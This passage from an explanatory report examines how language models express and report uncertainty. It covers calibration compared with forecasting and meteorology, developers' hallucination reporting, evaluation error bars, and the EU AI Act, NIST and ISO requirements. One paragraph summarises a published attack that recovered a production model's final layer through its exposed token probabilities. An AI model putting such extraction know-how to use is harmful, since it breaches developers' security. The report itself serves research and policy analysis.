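| Quantile forecasters | Quantiles for each time step | Later observations | Quantiles against the observed value |
| Language model in pretraining | Any text | None for most claims | Probability of the next token |

Forecasting models differ from language models in that they train on the thing they forecast, whereas language models train on what people wrote about it, true or false. Adler and colleagues instead suggest that forecasting models avoid overconfidence because their loss rewards calibration, while text models train on reconstruction or classification error. That contrast isn't quite right, because next-token training also penalises overconfidence.

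Pretraining on language has a suitable loss but applies it to the wrong outcome, and open-ended answers lack the other two conditions, a fixed list of outputs and a known truth. A multiple-choice exam has both, and GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on one. Damani and colleagues tied training to the truth by scoring stated confidence against correct answers, which nearly eliminated the calibration error on questions like those in training.

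A narrow task probably also helps. AlphaFold's confidence network scores only protein residues. The closest equivalent in language is the P(IK) training of Kadavath and colleagues, which also taught a model to predict its own graded results. That training carried over poorly from trivia to some other tasks. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time across data types, so how much each one contributes is uncertain.

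The comparison counts against blaming poor coverage on size or pretraining, because small conventional models can be much worse. In *FETS Benchmark* (2026), a test of energy forecasting, the 80% intervals of two standard tree-based methods had median shortfalls of 49 and 79 percentage points, which correspond to coverage of about 31% and 1%.

### Confidence on unfamiliar data

AlphaFold can be overconfident about unfamiliar sequences. *Folding the unfoldable 2* (2026) tested structure predictors on spurious sequences, which don't correspond to real proteins. For those of 50 residues or fewer, AlphaFold 3's average confidence score (pLDDT) was 81, which normally indicates a correct backbone. AlphaFold 2's average was 71.

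Forecasters can face unfamiliar data because the future may differ from the past. The 2026 study of 14 forecasters also tried to correct their quantiles using past errors. The correction reduced the overall calibration error by 67% when it was based on data drawn at random from the whole period, but by 37% when it was based on only the earliest fifth of the data, as it would have to be for a real user. Some of the errors had evidently changed over time.

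To make a long forecast, a model that can predict only a limited number of steps at once has to feed its own predictions back in as if they were observations. Adler and colleagues found that every forecaster that did this was overconfident over long ranges, and more so when it predicted fewer steps at a time. Keeping many random trajectories, which carries the uncertainty forward, reduced the overconfidence. Language models also build on their own earlier output, and usually continue from a single version of it.

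Forecasts are easier to check than chatbot answers because the true values soon become known. A power company can compare each day's predicted interval with actual demand and notice within weeks if coverage has dropped. Nobody grades most of a chatbot's answers, so a similar drop could go unnoticed until a developer pays people to check them.

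## Is there a standard procedure for reporting output uncertainty?

Meteorologists have a standard way to check probability forecasts. When the US National Weather Service gives a 30% chance of rain, it means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inches will fall at any given point in the area during a stated period. A rain gauge there then records whether that much fell. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the Brier score in 1950 to grade such forecasts, and the World Meteorological Organization sets standard scores so that forecasting centres can compare their results.

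Language models have no standard procedure for reporting output uncertainty. Chen and colleagues say that researchers lack even an agreed way to check uncertainty estimates against something outside the model, and that different methods produce scores on different scales.

### What a protocol would have to fix

A protocol would first have to define the event being predicted, as the rain forecast does. For a model's output, "correct" could mean true, supported by a document the user supplied, or able to pass a program's tests. The protocol would also have to specify how researchers obtain the model's confidence, including the prompt, reasoning setting and temperature.

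Even for a multiple-choice question, researchers must choose how to calculate a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and the remaining 0.50 goes to other tokens. A researcher can report 0.30 for A, or divide by the total for the four letters and report 0.60. Müller and colleagues warn that the second number only compares the options with each other and can hide the model's uncertainty about all of them. They also wrote four versions of their prompt and used the one that put the most probability on the answer letters. That was sensible, but a laboratory with a different prompt might get different confidences from the same model.

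The correctness rule needs the same care, because changing it can change which method ranks first. Chen and colleagues want every method to pass a test on programs or maths problems, where software can check the answers, before anyone uses it on open-ended text. For open-ended text, they want researchers to split each answer into single claims and check those against search engines, databases or formal proofs, which would be more trustworthy than asking another language model to judge them.

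The test also needs enough answers to measure calibration precisely. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 90 are right, the margin of error on that accuracy is about 6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a calibration error of 5 points. Checking ten levels of confidence this precisely takes about 1,000 answers. Chen and colleagues' preferred measure, the share of errors detected when fewer than 0.1% of right answers set off a false alarm, requires more answers. With 500 right answers, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.2%, which is already over the limit.

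For the measures themselves, researchers could borrow more from meteorology than the Brier score. Meteorologists split that score into three parts. If all the answers in group m have the same confidence cₘ, and the group's accuracy is aₘ, then

Brier = Σₘ (nₘ/N)(cₘ − aₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ/N)(aₘ − a)² + a(1 − a)

where a is the overall accuracy. The first part measures miscalibration, the second how well the confidences separate easy questions from hard ones, and the third how unpredictable the results are overall. For the ten geography and chemistry answers in the first section,

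0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225

Forecasters also compare the score with that of a simple reference, often the long-run frequency of rain. Here the reference is stating 60% every time, which scores 0.240, so

skill = 1 − 0.225/0.240 ≈ 0.06

The model's confidences were only 6% better than a constant, which is much easier to interpret than 0.225. A protocol should also require an interval around each measure. Researchers can estimate it by redrawing the questions at random many times, with repeats allowed, and checking how much the result varies.

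The last item is a check under changed conditions, which can mean new settings or new questions. For settings, Chen and colleagues propose averaging a method's AUROC over a range of temperatures, which they call the area under the stability curve. Suppose a method scores 0.55, 0.60, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.65 at five temperatures and a rival scores 0.75 at all of them. The first method has the higher peak but a lower average, 0.67. Chen and colleagues compare reporting only the peak to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Publishing the whole curve would be better than publishing the average, which includes temperatures that a given developer would never use.

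New questions are harder to plan for. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that reads medical images, trained in one hospital and used in another with different equipment. Its developers may have trained it to be uncertain about the kinds of corrupted images they knew of, but they can't cover every way the second hospital's images might differ. A protocol can require a test at a second hospital, but that test can't guarantee that the result will hold at a third.

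### What developers publish

A system card or model card is a document in which an AI company describes how it tested a new model. Recent cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report measurements of different things.

| Model | What the developer reports | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Responses with any factual error; responses that repeat a known error | Old conversations that users flagged as wrong |
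| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Right, wrong and declined answers; a net score | Factual questions answered without looking anything up |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | A general warning about hallucinations | None for this purpose |

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, but gives no measure of calibration or abstention. OpenAI chose conversations in which earlier models had probably made errors, and it warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The rates are therefore useful for comparing OpenAI's models with each other, but not for estimating how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use. Readers would also need to know which conversations were covered to interpret The Next Web's (2026) report that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen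 from 12.2% to 4.2%.

Even the comparison between models may be slightly unfair. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objected to the same kind of test for an earlier model, because questions chosen because old models failed them should give any new model a small advantage. Suppose an older and a newer model are each wrong in 10% of conversations but share only half of their errors. On a test made up of the older model's errors, the newer one is wrong half the time, although the two are equally reliable overall. Running the older model again shrinks the advantage, since it won't repeat all its mistakes.

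Whether errors are counted per claim or per response matters as much as the choice of questions. According to AIgazine, OpenAI reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are roughly compatible, because if a response contains seven independent claims, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5%. OpenAI also gave a rate of 10.9% for responses when the model couldn't browse the web. Advertisers and critics of the model could therefore truthfully cite error rates as far apart as 0.8% and 10.9%.

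Anthropic comes closer to reporting how Claude handles its own uncertainty. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, and the other answers stayed the same, just under half of the extra answers were right. In an invented example where right answers rose by 4 percentage points and wrong ones by 5, the net score would fall by only 1 point, but it would fall by 11 if each wrong answer subtracted 3 points. So a change that matters a great deal to a hospital or a law firm can barely move the published score.

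Anthropic also measures other kinds of honesty. For example, it reported that Claude Opus 4.7 rejects false premises 77.2% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, lists calibration among the properties Anthropic wants. It explains calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low, which describes good behaviour but is not a statistical test.

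Google publishes the least. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists tests of reasoning, coding, tool use, images, languages and long documents, but not calibration. The card for its successor, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, refers readers to the earlier card for known limitations. FeedBagel's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* reports that the company wouldn't give the rate for that model. Google says hallucination rates have fallen steadily and points to FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark it uses to track accuracy.

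These figures can't be compared across companies. A net score on factual questions and an error rate on flagged conversations measure different things, and neither measures calibration.

### Token probabilities and what users see

Outsiders could measure some of this if developers released token probabilities, but developers have done so inconsistently. OpenAI added them to its chat API in December 2023, but early reasoning models such as o1 didn't return them. As of 2025, Google offered them for some Gemini models through its cloud service, and Anthropic didn't offer them for Claude.

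Developers have a security reason to limit the probabilities they release. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the probabilities available through OpenAI's interface to work out the final layer of two of its older, smaller models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their interfaces return. But releasing only the probability of the chosen answer would reveal far less and would still help test calibration on multiple-choice questions.

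More access alone wouldn't solve the problem. Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, pushes nearly all the probability onto one answer option and makes these probabilities less reliable as measures of confidence. The effect seems weaker in some developers' reasoning models than in others'.

Ordinary users see less than programmers do. Müller and colleagues observed in February 2026 that popular products still lacked methods for estimating uncertainty, after several years of research. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard had a button that highlighted statements according to whether a web search found similar or conflicting text. This check against outside sources may well be more useful than a confidence score, but it didn't measure how likely the model was to be wrong.

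Displaying a confidence level could also do harm, and a badly calibrated 95% beside every answer would probably be worse than no number. Rudner and Toner stress that users need to understand when an uncertainty estimate is itself unreliable, and that a system showing high confidence can still be wrong in a situation its developers did not foresee.

### Error bars answer a different question

Researchers do have guidance on a related problem, the margin of error on a benchmark score. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

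√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

so the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.028, or about 74.5% to 85.5%. If the questions are a random sample from some larger pool, intervals calculated in this way will contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool about 95% of the time.

The interval does not measure how likely any one of the 200 answers is to be wrong. A model with an 80% chance of being right on each question could produce the same score and interval as a model certain to get 160 questions right and the other 40 wrong. With 20,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about half a percentage point on either side, but the chance that a particular answer is wrong would not change.

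*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, is the best-known guide to margins of error on evaluation scores. Miller recommends publishing a standard error with every score and adjusting it when results come in related groups. Suppose a researcher asks 150 questions ten times each and the model is right 80% of the time. Treating these as 1,500 independent results gives a margin of 2.0 percentage points. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, there are only 150 independent results, and the margin is 6.4 points.

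Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose one scores 80% and the other 76% on the same 200 questions. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. But if the models differ on only 12 questions, and the first is right on 10 of those, the margin falls to about 3.3 points, so the first model is probably better.

Sam Bowyer and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers shouldn't rely on the usual standard error formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though perfect accuracy were certain. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%.

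Many published comparisons have no error bars, and McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, complain that researchers claim leaderboard records by very narrow margins without them. A ± sign can also mean several things. McGinness and Baumgartner ran three sets of 100 logic problems, with one, two and three steps of reasoning, and reported half the range of the three accuracies as the uncertainty. With one of their prompts, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.85 ± 0.01. The 95% margin from sampling 300 problems is about 0.04, so the 0.01 mostly shows that the three accuracies happened to be close. GPT-4's 0.83 ± 0.12 with a plain prompt probably overstates the sampling error, because it includes real differences in difficulty between the sets.

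Reporting practice is improving in places. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for some of Astra's results, on resistance to prompts designed to get around its safety training. But even perfect error bars on every published score would not let users identify which answers to doubt.

### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act places its main accuracy requirements on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and developers must declare "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Both requirements concern the system as a whole. Article 13 comes closer to individual outputs by requiring enough transparency for the organisations using a system "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A confidence score could help with that, but the article doesn't require one. For general-purpose models, Article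 53 requires technical documentation that includes the model's evaluation results, but it doesn't specify a measure of calibration.

The Act's drafters knew that methods for measurement were unfinished. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to work with metrology (measurement science) bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework calls for performance assessment "with associated measures of uncertainty" and for accuracy figures to be paired with "clearly defined and realistic test sets" that represent expected use. OpenAI's flagged conversations are deliberately unrepresentative, so they wouldn't meet that description on their own. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI uses the term confabulation for "confidently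 stated but erroneous or false content". It suggests many ways to test for and manage confabulation, but does not require a probability for each output.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers parts of the problem. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort inputs into fixed classes. Neither gives a procedure for reporting a model's confidence in a free-text answer.

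ISO is much stricter about physical measurement. It co-publishes the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which has laboratories define the quantity, list every source of error, estimate each one and combine them. If a thermometer's repeated readings contribute 0.03 °C and its calibration certificate 0.04 °C, the combined uncertainty is

√(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 °C

and the laboratory might report 21.40 ± 0.10 °C, doubling the figure for roughly 95% coverage. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, makes this an obligation: "Laboratories shall identify the contributions to measurement uncertainty." No clause quoted above for AI systems is as specific.

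The guide's formulas don't carry over to chatbots, because an error such as naming the wrong capital city has no numerical size. But the guide's first step, which requires a laboratory to define what it is measuring before it states an uncertainty, still applies.

### Why the gap persists

The lack of a standard procedure is partly due to technical problems. Rudner and Toner argue that nobody can guarantee good uncertainty estimates without unrealistic assumptions about the situations a system will encounter, and that the best available option is for the system to do well on carefully designed tests. Checking the estimates is also hard, because nobody can observe how uncertain a model should have been.

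These difficulties explain why nobody can promise that a chatbot's confidence will be accurate everywhere, but not why developers publish so little about how accurate it is on known tests. Academics with far fewer resources have measured stated confidence on thousands of questions. OpenAI is also capable of great precision about scoring. To stop long answers from inflating results on a medical benchmark, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 becomes

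68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000)/500 ≈ 64.7

A company that can agree on that rule could agree on one for confidence.

Commercial incentives probably explain more of the lack of reporting. A developer that publishes a poor calibration plot gives competitors material for their advertising, while one that publishes nothing loses little, because customers have no comparable figure to ask for. Institutions matter too. Weather services routinely check their forecasts against rain gauge readings, which are collected regardless of how accurate the forecasts are. No public body collects the outcomes of chatbot answers, and most of those outcomes are never recorded.

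The lack of a standard procedure may also partly reflect a sensible doubt that one protocol could suit every use. Rudner and Toner describe a doctor who would order different tests for a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease and one with a 30% chance. The doctor needs accurate probabilities, including very small ones. A programmer deciding which of 50 code changes to review first only needs them ranked by how likely they are to contain errors, and someone asking for a poem needs neither. A single required score would serve at least one of these people badly, and developers would soon train their models to do well on it.

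This is a good argument against a universal score but a weak one against common reporting rules. Meteorologists also use different formulas to score rain and temperature forecasts, but others can check their work because they state what they predicted, how they observed the outcome and which score they used. Developers could go further and release the model's answer, its confidence and the mark it received for each test question. Müller and colleagues published the raw uncertainty scores from their comparison. With records like these, a hospital could apply a stricter correctness rule or look only at medical questions, without waiting for the field to agree on a measure.
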